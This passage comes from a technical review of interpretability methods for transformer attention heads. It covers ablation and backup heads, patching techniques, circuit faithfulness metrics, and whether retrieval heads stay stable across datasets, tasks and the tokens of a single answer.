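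The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled retrieval heads in six Pythia models on the same kind of name sentences. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected other heads at their outputs from the intact run. These included backup heads and copy-suppression heads. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, and they lower it less when those earlier heads are disabled.

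| Model | Direct contribution of the disabled heads | Loss of margin, other heads free to respond | Loss of margin, selected heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smaller model, the margin rose slightly after the ablation. Anyone using an ordinary test would have concluded that the retrieval heads were useless, although they had contributed 0.80 logits. The larger model made up much less of the loss. These results cover one simple task and compare models of different sizes, not a model before and after fine-tuning. But they show why ablation alone can give the wrong answer about whether a head has kept its role, as it would with head H in the law-firm example.

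Besides holding other heads fixed, one can look for the backups. Gong and colleagues measure how much damage removing each remaining head does, first with the main heads working and then with them disabled. Suppose removing head B does no damage in the intact model but does 0.8 logits of damage once head A is gone. That increase marks B as a likely backup for A. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this increase placed a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40 percent, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

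### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another. Usually, a researcher runs the model on two prompts with the same structure but different answers, then inserts one head's output from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts towards that of the second prompt, the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Resample ablation is the same operation, but researchers usually use it to remove information rather than to see how the answer shifts.

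The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Inserting a head's output from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the model needs the head's usual information. Inserting the head's normal output into a corrupted run tests whether that information is enough to restore the answer. If two heads carry the same information, corrupting one may change nothing, even though restoring one may recover the answer.

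Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from the head. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives, which makes it possible to trace a chain of heads backwards from the answer. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did this in Llama 7B with prompts about objects in boxes. They first patched each head's direct route to the output, using outputs from a prompt with different objects, box labels and question. Each route's score was

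$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ and $p_{\text{patch}}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer before and after the patch. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25. The heads with the most negative scores wrote the answer. Prakash and colleagues then looked for earlier heads that affected the queries or values of those heads, and repeated the search to find further groups.

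Path patching could detect the change in head G in the law-firm example, even though disabling G lowers the score by 25 points both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, patching G's direct route to the output would change the name in the answer. Afterwards, that patch would have little effect, but patching the route from G to the later head's query would have a large effect.

### Finding out what a head carries

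Knowing that a head matters and where its output goes still leaves open what the output means. Desiderata-based component masking tests this with pairs of prompts that give different answers for different kinds of information. Prakash and colleagues used it to ask whether heads carried the object, the box label or the object's position. Here is an input of the kind they used:

- **Original prompt:** The key is in Box P, the lamp is in Box Q, the coin is in Box R. Box P contains the
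- **Alternate prompt:** The shoe is in Box D, the fork is in Box E, the drum is in Box F. Box F contains the

The original answer is "key" and the alternate answer is "drum". A researcher can copy the outputs of some heads from the alternate run into the original run. If those heads carry the object itself, the model should answer "drum". If they carry its position, which is third in the alternate prompt, the model should answer "coin", the third object in the original. To test for labels, the alternate prompt would end by asking about Box Q, and heads that carry the label would make the model answer "lamp".

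The method gives each head a switch, on for patched and off for unpatched. It uses gradient descent, rather than trying every possible group, to find a small group of heads that makes the target answer as likely as possible. This can find heads that have an effect only when patched together. Prakash and colleagues then tested the selected heads on 500 new examples for each kind of information and repeated the test ten times with different samples.

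To test whether the heads kept their roles, they patched the same heads in fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B and checked whether the same answers appeared. This comes closer to testing function than ablation does, but only for the alternatives included in the experiment. If a head carries a fourth kind of information, none of the target answers may appear.

### Moving a head's output between models

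Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another running on the same input. Suppose the base model answers "lamp" to the prompt about the key, while its fine-tuned version answers "key". A researcher can rerun the base model, replacing the output of head 19 in layer 16 at the last token with the same head's output from the fine-tuned model. If the base model now answers "key", the fine-tuned head's output contains something that fixes the mistake. In practice, Prakash and colleagues patched groups of heads and measured accuracy over many prompts.

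Moving a head's output from one model to another works only if both models use the same internal coordinates. Suppose a large value in entry 3 of the residual stream means "key" in one model, while entry 7 holds the same information in the other. Renumbering the entries, and the rows and columns of every matrix to match, wouldn't change what either model computes on its own. But an output moved between them would mean something different or nothing. There is no reason to expect models trained from separate random starts to share coordinates. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, though further training could change them.

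Prakash and colleagues recognised that their models might have encoded information differently. But transplants from some heads raised the base model's accuracy, so the encodings were at least partly compatible. A failed transplant would have been harder to interpret, because the head might have carried the right information in a form the base model couldn't use.

A successful transplant also has more than one possible explanation. The fine-tuned head may do its job better, or it may do the same job on better input from earlier layers. Patching only its query, key or value inputs could help to separate these two explanations. The transplanted output may also be larger rather than more accurate, which a researcher could check by rescaling it to the size of the original head's output.

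### Scoring connections

Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model. Llama 2 7B has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, before counting the feed-forward blocks. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients estimates the effects of all connections, or edges, together. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, give the score of an edge $E$ as

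$$\Delta L(E) \approx \left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the normal and corrupted prompts, $L$ is the loss and $e_k$ is one of $m$ points between the two activations. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes at each point. Multiplying the average gradient by the difference between the two activations estimates how much a real patch would change the loss. They used $m = 5$ and kept the highest-scoring 5 percent of edges as the circuit.

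The average matters because the gradient at a single point can mislead. In an invented example, an edge has a one-dimensional activation $e$, and the loss is $1 - e$ below $e = 1$ and 0 above it. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, so a real patch raises the loss from 0 to 1. At $e = 2$, the gradient is 0, so the edge looks irrelevant. At five evenly spaced points, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −2, gives an estimate of 0.8.

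The estimate depends on the method, however. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different measure of how much each component contributes. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Anyone who used one method on a base model and the other on its fine-tuned version could easily mistake the change of method for a change in the circuit.

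### How good is a circuit?

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

$F(M)$ is the performance of the whole model and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit. Prakash and colleagues use this ratio with accuracy as the measure and mean ablation outside the circuit, though they disable only heads and leave every feed-forward block running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) first subtracts $F(\emptyset)$, the performance with everything disabled, from both terms. Wang, Hu and colleagues use $1 - |F(M) - F(C)|/F(M)$. Suppose the whole model scores 0.8 and the fully disabled one scores 0.2:

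| Formula | Circuit scores 0.6 | Circuit scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| After subtracting the disabled model's score | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| One minus the relative difference | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The choice of ablation can matter much more than the choice of formula. The original study of the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the logit margin, its measure of faithfulness. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method and got values ranging from below 0 to above 100 percent. Faithfulness rose substantially when they disabled individual connections instead of whole heads. It was lower when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they disabled components at every token instead of only at the positions outside the circuit.

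Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model's margin is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 3/2.25, or 133 percent, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 100 and 400, gives 250 percent. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model much better on average than on many individual prompts.

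The correct circuit can depend on how the task is defined, so methods can disagree without any of them measuring it badly. Miller and colleagues tested tiny transformers whose programs they knew exactly. In one, a connection carried only the positions of tokens, which were the same on every input. The program needed that connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, so whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

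Newer work has the same problem. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits by replacing outside activations with those from a corrupted prompt. When it switched to mean ablation, circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92. Mean ablation is also not an especially strict test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that its circuits were much less likely to pass even one part of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs instead of with their average.

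Random circuits are a useful check here too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. So not just any set of that size would do, but a different circuit might still do equally well. A faithful circuit can also leave out backup heads, which aren't needed while the main heads are working. Researchers therefore test completeness by disabling the circuit and checking that the rest of the model can't do the task.

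Faithfulness can fall from one model to another even when the circuit improves. Suppose a circuit scores 0.60 in a base model that also scores 0.60, so its faithfulness is 1. After fine-tuning, the same circuit scores 0.72 and the whole model scores 0.80, so faithfulness is 0.90. The heads now perform the task better, but other components have also begun to contribute.

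## Do the same heads matter on different datasets and tasks?

In an early direct test, described in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) disabled heads one at a time in two models and measured the effect on two datasets for each. One model translated English into French. The other was BERT, an early Google model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model's two datasets contained different kinds of text. The effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. Michel and colleagues suggested that these heads are "universally" important.

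With a correlation of 0.5, the effects of removing heads on one dataset account for only a quarter of the variation in the effects on the other. The rest could be noise or a real difference between the datasets. Most heads had little effect. In the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, removing a head changed the score significantly for only 8 of 96 heads, and improved it for four of those. If half the variation in each set of measurements were noise, the correlation would be only 0.5 even if each head mattered equally on both datasets. A few heads with very large effects could also produce the correlation while the rest disagreed. Because both datasets tested translation, the result doesn't show whether the same heads matter for other tasks.

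Noise can be much lower than that. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, disabled each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects on two separate sets of 100 examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer, which reflects small losses of confidence that a count of right answers would miss. With so little noise, a correlation of 0.5 between datasets would mean that the model relied on substantially different heads for each.

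### Two datasets for one skill

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads found on one mathematics dataset also matter on another. They disabled random groups of heads about 100 times, recorded the accuracy each time, and used a regression to find a small number of heads that explained the drops in accuracy. They then disabled the top five heads in Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K contains word problems, and Arithmetic contains plain calculations. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell.

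| Heads found on | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 60.2 | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 37.2 | 67.2 | 0.2 |

Heads found on MBPP, a set of programming problems, lowered accuracy by 12 points there and by 16 points on HumanEval, another set.

Disabling the top five heads from one mathematics dataset did almost as much damage on the other, even though the two lists shared only two heads. This is probably because a couple of heads account for most of the damage. Disabling only head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Earlier researchers had found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The other heads on the lists matter much less, so which of them make the top five is partly chance. Even on GSM8K alone, the random-group method found on average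 only 33 percent of the top five heads that one-at-a-time ablation found, rising to 53 percent with 300 groups. The 40 percent overlap between datasets is therefore not evidence that the model uses different heads for each.

Small samples can also make two datasets look different when they aren't. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* tested head stability in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model that turns texts into vectors for search, by measuring the attention from each question to the clue that links one fact to the next. With too few MuSiQue examples, the top eight of the tested layer's 32 heads differed from the top eight for 2Wiki, and a researcher could have attributed this to the dataset. Once the MuSiQue sample was large enough, the same eight heads came out on top for both datasets. Two random lists of eight would share only two heads on average, and would match completely about once in 10.5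 million tries.

This is strong evidence that the scores persist, but only for one layer and for questions chosen because they have a linking clue. The experiment didn't disable the heads, so it doesn't show that performance on both datasets depends on them.

### Eight tasks from company filings

*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, tested whether the heads that matter for one task also matter for others. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator, and ranked query-focused retrieval heads for each task in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then disabled the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within each model, accuracy fell broadly across the other tasks, as one would expect if the tasks use a common pool of heads.

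However, some tasks may be easier to break than others. Suppose a model fails to find the auditor's name no matter which task's heads are removed, but can still almost always find the year the company was founded. We could then learn little from its failures on the auditor task about which other tasks use the same heads.

Anand and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing models. They tested whether the same tasks had the most destructive heads in different models. After they controlled for the number of disabled heads, the damage done by each task's heads in one model accounted for only 2 to 15 percent of the variation in another. How much each task suffered was more consistent, with 18 to 59 percent of the variation shared between models. A task's fragility therefore seems to depend partly on the task itself, while the damage its heads do seems to depend mostly on the model.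 These percentages are rough because there were only eight tasks.

All eight tasks ask for a fact stated in the same kind of document. Less similar tasks can share fewer heads. Zhao and colleagues found that the heads used for question answering and citation were much less similar than those used for different question-answering tasks. A single list of heads for a whole task can also hide variation within each answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that different heads retrieve information at different points in an answer.

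### Recognising a task and learning it

A model can often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) divides this ability into two parts. If the examples label film reviews as positive or negative, the model has to recognise that the answer should be one of those two words and learn which reviews get which label.

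They score each head for both jobs. Let $a$ be the head's output at the end of the prompt, and let $w_y$ be the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of label $y$. $P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the label vectors, and $y^*$ is the correct label. The scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y \ne y^*}\, a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_y)}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

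A head has a high recognition score if its output points strongly towards the labels in general. It has a high learning score if the part of its output that concerns the labels favours the correct label.

They listed the top 3 percent of heads on each score for seven classification datasets, including film reviews and pairs of sentences where one may imply the other. Across the 21 pairs of datasets, the recognition lists overlapped more than the learning lists, and their rankings were more closely correlated. Because both kinds of list came from the same prompts in the same models, differences in task similarity or sample size can't explain why the recognition heads transferred better.

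Noise in the learning score might explain some of it, though. Suppose two labels have perpendicular vectors of length 1. One head adds 3 in the direction of the right label and 1 in the direction of the wrong one, so it scores 3.16 for recognition and 0.63 for learning. Another adds only 0.3 in the direction of the right label and nothing in the direction of the wrong one, so it scores 0.3 for recognition and 1 for learning. Heads with very little influence can therefore rank high for learning, and small random changes in their outputs could change the ranking.

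Ablation supports the distinction between the two jobs. Disabling the top recognition heads in Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Disabling the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10 percent but lowered accuracy by about 30 percent, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often chose the wrong one.

Even the recognition heads matter less with some labels. When Yang, Cho and Inoue kept the same reviews but replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", disabling these heads did little damage, because the model no longer needed them to identify the possible answers.

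### Examples or instructions

A prompt can show a task through examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:", or state it in words, as in "The capital city of Japan is". In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output described the task in both formats. They counted a head if, on at least 10 percent of prompts, any of the ten tokens its output most strongly promoted described the task. Over 17 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two formats shared an average of 73 percent of these heads. The comparison included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

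Whether the same heads matter depends on which heads one looks for. Yang, Li and colleagues cite earlier work on function vectors, which are combined outputs of certain heads that can make a model perform a task. That work found mostly different heads when the task was presented through examples than when it was presented through instructions. Heads whose outputs literally name the task may be unusually likely to matter in both cases.

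To test what the heads do, Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one format, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from example prompts and from instruction prompts raised accuracy in much the same way. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not, even though the two tasks shared some heads. A shared head can produce different information for each task. Head 25 in layer 16, for example, is on the lists for both naming a capital and naming a product's maker, but it promoted words for cities in the first task and words for companies in the second.

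### Related and unrelated facts

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied heads that cause a mistake. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to output "Tokyo". They searched Llama 3.1 8B for heads whose removal reduces this effect, separately for each of 19 relations (such as country and capital, or object and colour) in four families. Each search produced a list of 80 heads, which they tested on the other relations.

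Let $M$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one. The share of the lost margin that disabling a set of heads $S$ restores is

$$R_S = \frac{M_S(\text{distracted}) - M(\text{distracted})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{distracted})}$$

If the margin is 5 without the distracting sentence, 2 with it and 3.5 once the heads are disabled, then $R_S$ is 0.5. To compare lists fairly, Zheng and Shi took each list's recovery on a relation and subtracted the average across all lists. This deals with the problem from the company filings, that some tasks may respond strongly to any list.

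Lists of heads found on the relation being tested scored 0.51 above average. Lists from another relation in the same family scored only 0.07 above average, and lists from a different family scored 0.05 below. The average list could still have a substantial effect, so a score just below average doesn't mean the heads failed to transfer.

The relations also shared a core of heads. A search on a mixture of all the relations produced a list of 80 heads that shared an average of 33 with each single-relation list, compared with about six by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 appeared on at least one single-relation list, but this is weaker evidence, since 19 random lists of 80 would together include about 63 of any 80 heads. Stronger evidence is that disabling the 80 heads that appeared on the most lists gave a recovery of 1.35, more than enough to undo the distraction, while disabling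 rarely selected heads gave only 0.08.

These results suggest that a head's function is a better predictor of whether it will transfer than the broad similarity of the tasks. Heads with a general function, such as identifying the possible answers or copying from earlier text, recur across datasets, while heads tied to a particular mapping or relation vary more. Sample size matters most for weaker, lower-ranked heads. No study here varied all three factors together.

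### Shared mechanism or general damage?

Disabling the heads for one task may harm another because the tasks share a mechanism, or because the model needs those heads for almost everything. Bair and colleagues found several heads of the second kind. Disabling head 29 in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, programming scores by 63 and general test scores by 38. The model sometimes repeated one sentence or printed nothing but backticks. They removed such heads from their lists before testing transfer, which is why the general scores in the table above barely change.

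A control task can rule out general damage only if its score has room to fall. Huang used arithmetic as the control for copying, but GPT-2 small got every arithmetic question wrong, so disabling any set of heads would have looked harmless to arithmetic if judged by accuracy. Disabling one of the top five copying heads did lower the log-probability of the right answer, by an average of 0.41 on copying and about 0.27 on arithmetic. Disabling other heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of only 0.05 on copying. But the difference between the two tasks was not clearly larger than it was for random heads ($p = 0.078$), and the evidence was weaker still in a rerun with 500 examples ($p = 0.274$). The heads mattered for copying, but there was no reliable evidence that they were specific to it. The same test did find specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller model ($p = 0.001$).

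The effect of disabling random heads can also differ between models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effect of disabling heads with apparent roles in logical reasoning with that of disabling heads without such roles. In Qwen3 models, disabling the first group did much more damage. In a Mistral model, accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so the drop was not evidence that the first group had a specific role.

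Questions that a model can answer from memory help test whether disabling retrieval heads damages the model generally. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) used questions such as which country Paris belongs to. Disabling the retrieval heads it identified severely reduced the models' ability to use information in the prompt but left their answers from memory close to normal, which general damage can't easily explain.

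Another control is to disable only the heads that the two tasks' lists don't share. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recommends excluding shared heads when comparing two kinds of heads, since longer lists overlap more. The same idea applies to transfer between tasks. If disabling the heads found only on task A's list still badly damages performance on task B, the cause is probably general damage to the model or an incomplete list for B. If the damage disappears, it came from the shared heads.

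Anand and colleagues also restored the normal outputs of the retrieval heads they had disabled, which recovered a substantial part, and sometimes nearly all, of the lost log-probability. Restoring the outputs of low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not recover it, so the retrieval heads were carrying information that the model needed for its answer. When Zheng and Shi disabled the heads on their lists, the model became more likely to prefer the right answer, while disabling random heads had almost no effect or made things worse. Disabling the heads on their mixed-relation list also left the model's ability to complete facts without a distracting sentence almost intact. Disabling those on the single-relation lists harmed that ability more, so some of them probably help with recalling facts as well as with copying.

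Even heads that pass these tests may not perform the same computation on every prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that mattered for adding and subtracting times. Disabling them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head's output while the model read the prompt undid 82 percent of the damage from disabling it. Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction. The head's output therefore carried something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

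The successful transfers between examples and instructions were made into bare prompts that didn't state a task, so they may not conflict with this result. Quirke found the same contrast with a function vector in Qwen. The vector raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. A patch may therefore fail because the prompt already specifies another task, even if the head's output can supply a task when none is given.

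## Does the set of retrieval heads stay fixed within a single answer?

Lists of retrieval heads rely on scores averaged over many tokens. A head that copies only three tokens of a ten-token needle gets a retrieval score of 0.3. A head can therefore stay on the list across datasets even if the model uses it for only part of each answer.

### Heads that are active in every test

Wu and colleagues also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one needle token. If $c_{h,x}$ is the number of needle tokens that head $h$ copies in test $x$, then over $n$ tests

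$$\text{frequency}_h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_{h,x} \ge 1]$$

A head that copies one token of a ten-token needle in every test has a retrieval score of 0.1 and a frequency of 1. A head that copies the whole needle in one test out of ten, and nothing in the others, has the same score but a frequency of 0.1.

In the 80,000-token version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads had a frequency of 1, meaning that they were active in every test, though not necessarily at every token. In a version of Yi 6B for texts of up to 200,000 tokens, 36 heads did. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". The tests used only three needles.

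The weaker heads do contribute. When Wu and colleagues disabled only the strongest heads, the models began to report only part of the needle, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. When they disabled more heads, the models made up answers more often.

### Counting active heads at every token

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored heads separately at each token of the answer. They counted a head as active at a token if its largest attention weight was on a needle token identical to the one the model wrote, which is essentially the copy score before averaging. The needle contained a "magic word", a random string of 32 digits and letters with hyphens, so no model could have memorised it. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads in five models with a fixed list of each model's top 20 heads by average score.

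Llama 3.1 8B had about 13 active retrieval heads per token, but 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at some point. The active heads had a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 with the fixed list, and the other models ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. The sets active at consecutive tokens had a similarity of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and as high as 0.51 in the other models. Lin and colleagues concluded that even a longer fixed list would leave out most of the active heads.

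### How much overlap was possible?

Their own figures contradict that conclusion. Let $A$ be the set of active heads and $S$ a fixed list of $k$ heads. The two can share at most $|A|$ heads, and together they contain at least $k$, so

$$J = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|} \le \frac{|A|}{k}$$

If all 13 active heads were on the top-20 list, the similarity would be only 13/20, or 0.65. The observed similarity of 0.35 is a little over half of that.

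When Lin and colleagues lengthened the list to 100 heads, the similarity in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.12. They took this as evidence that the active heads do not rotate within a slightly larger pool. But the maximum possible similarity also fell, to 0.13. The same inequality implies that at least $kJ$ heads are shared, which here is 100 × 0.1236, or 12.4 of the 13 active heads. At least 95 percent of the active heads were therefore on the top-100 list, compared with about 10 percent for a random list of that length.

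| Model | Active heads per token | Similarity to top 20 (maximum) | Similarity to top 100 (maximum) | Share of active heads in top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 0.35 (0.65) | 0.124 (0.130) | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.096 (0.097) | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 0.46 (1.00) | 0.180 (0.202) | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 0.21 (0.31) | 0.061 (0.062) | 99% |
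| Phi-4 mini | 6.1 | 0.18 (0.31) | 0.061 (0.061) | 99% |

The maxima and the last column follow from the published averages if those averages cover the same tokens, which may not be true for Llama 2 13B. Lin and colleagues also report how evenly activity is spread over heads. Their figure for this model is equivalent to 134 equally active heads, which is impossible if 99 percent of the activity falls on 100 heads.

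This makes the 238 heads in Llama 3.1 8B less impressive. At least 138 of them are outside the top 100, and together these account for fewer than one active head per token. Some may have qualified by accident, because if the magic word contains the same character twice, a head that attends to the wrong copy still counts as active. The all-or-nothing score also exaggerates change, because a tiny shift in attention can switch a head from active to inactive.

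Still, the active set changes within the pool. Two sets of 13 heads with a similarity of 0.28 share five or six heads. Two random draws of 13 from a pool of 100 would share fewer than two on average, so consecutive tokens share more heads than chance would produce, but fewer than half. Part of the difference comes from the number of active heads, which varies widely in Llama 3.1 8B (the standard deviation is nearly 8). For example, if one token had 6 active heads and the next had those same 6 plus 14 others, the similarity would be only 0.3.

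### Disabling the heads that are active now

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the heads that are active at each token. They had Llama 3.1 8B compute a token normally, noted the active heads, discarded the token, disabled those heads and computed the token again. The model then failed to reproduce the magic word in nearly all settings. Disabling the same number of heads on average, either from the top of the fixed list or at random, caused failures in only some settings.

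This comparison favors the momentary set. A head is in that set only if its attention peaks on the token the model is about to write, so disabling the set removes every such head. Disabling thirteen heads from the fixed list usually includes some that are inactive at that moment and leaves several active ones working. The two treatments also disable the same number of heads only on average. At a token with 25 active heads, the first disables 25 and the second about 13. It would be fairer to choose the heads for each position in the answer from a different run, with a different magic word.

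In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues disabled the active heads a few at a time. Once five or more were off, other heads from the fixed top-20 list became active. At the token where their number peaked, between 4.5 and 7 of them were active on average. Accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were off. Lin and colleagues infer that heads on the fixed list cannot replace the momentarily active ones. But more than half of this model's active heads are on that list, so the experiment had already disabled many of the possible replacements.

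They repeated the work on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They scored each head at each token by the share of its attention that went to the supporting facts, ignoring attention to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens. This score doesn't depend on the token the model writes, so the test is less circular. Disabling the momentary heads again did more damage than disabling fixed or random ones.

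### Does the model plan which heads to use?

The model's final vector at each token was closely related to the set of active heads. Lin and colleagues measured this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The highest correlation was 0.966 with the heads active at the same token, 0.931 with those at the next token and 0.915 with those at the one after that. They also trained a small neural network to predict the active heads from the vector at the same token. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed heads and false alarms, was between 0.80 and 0.86.

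They interpret this as a sign of internal planning. The results for the same token can't show that, because the final vector already includes the heads' output at that token. The results for later tokens could, but there is a simpler explanation. Every magic word has the same format, so the vector may only indicate how far the model has got through the word, and consecutive tokens share many of their active heads.

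Lin and colleagues hid the HotpotQA passages from each model and, when it seemed unsure, revealed only the parts that five chosen heads attended to most. The five heads were either fixed or picked afresh by a trained network. In Llama 3.1 8B, answers scored 55.9 with the changing heads, 51.0 with the fixed ones and about 37 with random ones, so the fixed heads provided most of the improvement over random. The changing heads scored only 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than the fixed ones in three other models, and 3.9 points lower in Llama 3.2 3B.

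### When the active set changes

Much of the change may happen at particular moments. In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) scored each head by its largest attention weight on any one position in the prompt, leaving out the start and the most recent tokens. They ranked the heads over the whole answer and checked how well the ranking from a single token predicted this one. The average rank correlation was 0.58 for the last token of the prompt and 0.77 for the first token of the answer.

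On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the head ranking from the first answer token had a much lower correlation with the ranking for the whole answer, at 0.41. Answers there begin with about five tokens of layout and syntax, such as the marker that opens a block of code. Using the first token with real content instead raised the correlation to 0.77. So the ranking shifts when the model moves from processing the prompt to generating the answer, and again on tokens that only carry formatting, but it is steadier across the content. A correlation of 0.77 still allows some heads to change rank, and the overlap between the two rankings may raise it, since the whole-answer ranking includes the token used to predict it.

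The timing of head selection matters when pruning a model's memory. Go and Park cut the stored keys and values in Llama 3.1 8B to a tenth and gave the most important heads the largest share. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, accuracy was 89.3 percent when they chose those heads at the first content token and 78.7 percent when they chose them from the prompt. On 10 of 12 kinds of task, an existing method that adapts to each prompt while the model reads it identified the important heads less accurately than a fixed list averaged over other texts.

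How many heads a model needs, and which ones, also depends on the input. *Deja Vu* (2023) kept only the heads with the largest outputs for each input and could drop up to 80 percent of heads on average, but different inputs needed different heads. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) classified heads as local or long-context at each token and found significantly fewer long-context heads on a task the model could solve without the context.

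### The same evidence in a different order

Rearranging the evidence can change which heads a search selects. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia 410M a sequence of 200 Bs and Cs followed by 50 As. They measured how far the model's preference between two arbitrary words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for a small set of heads responsible for the shift. With the Bs first, the search selected only head 2 in layer 10. With the Cs first, it selected 12 other heads.

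Two lists with nothing in common can still do much the same job. To test this, they patched in the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs. If $\Delta$ is the real shift and $\Gamma$ is the shift that the patch produces, the score is

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

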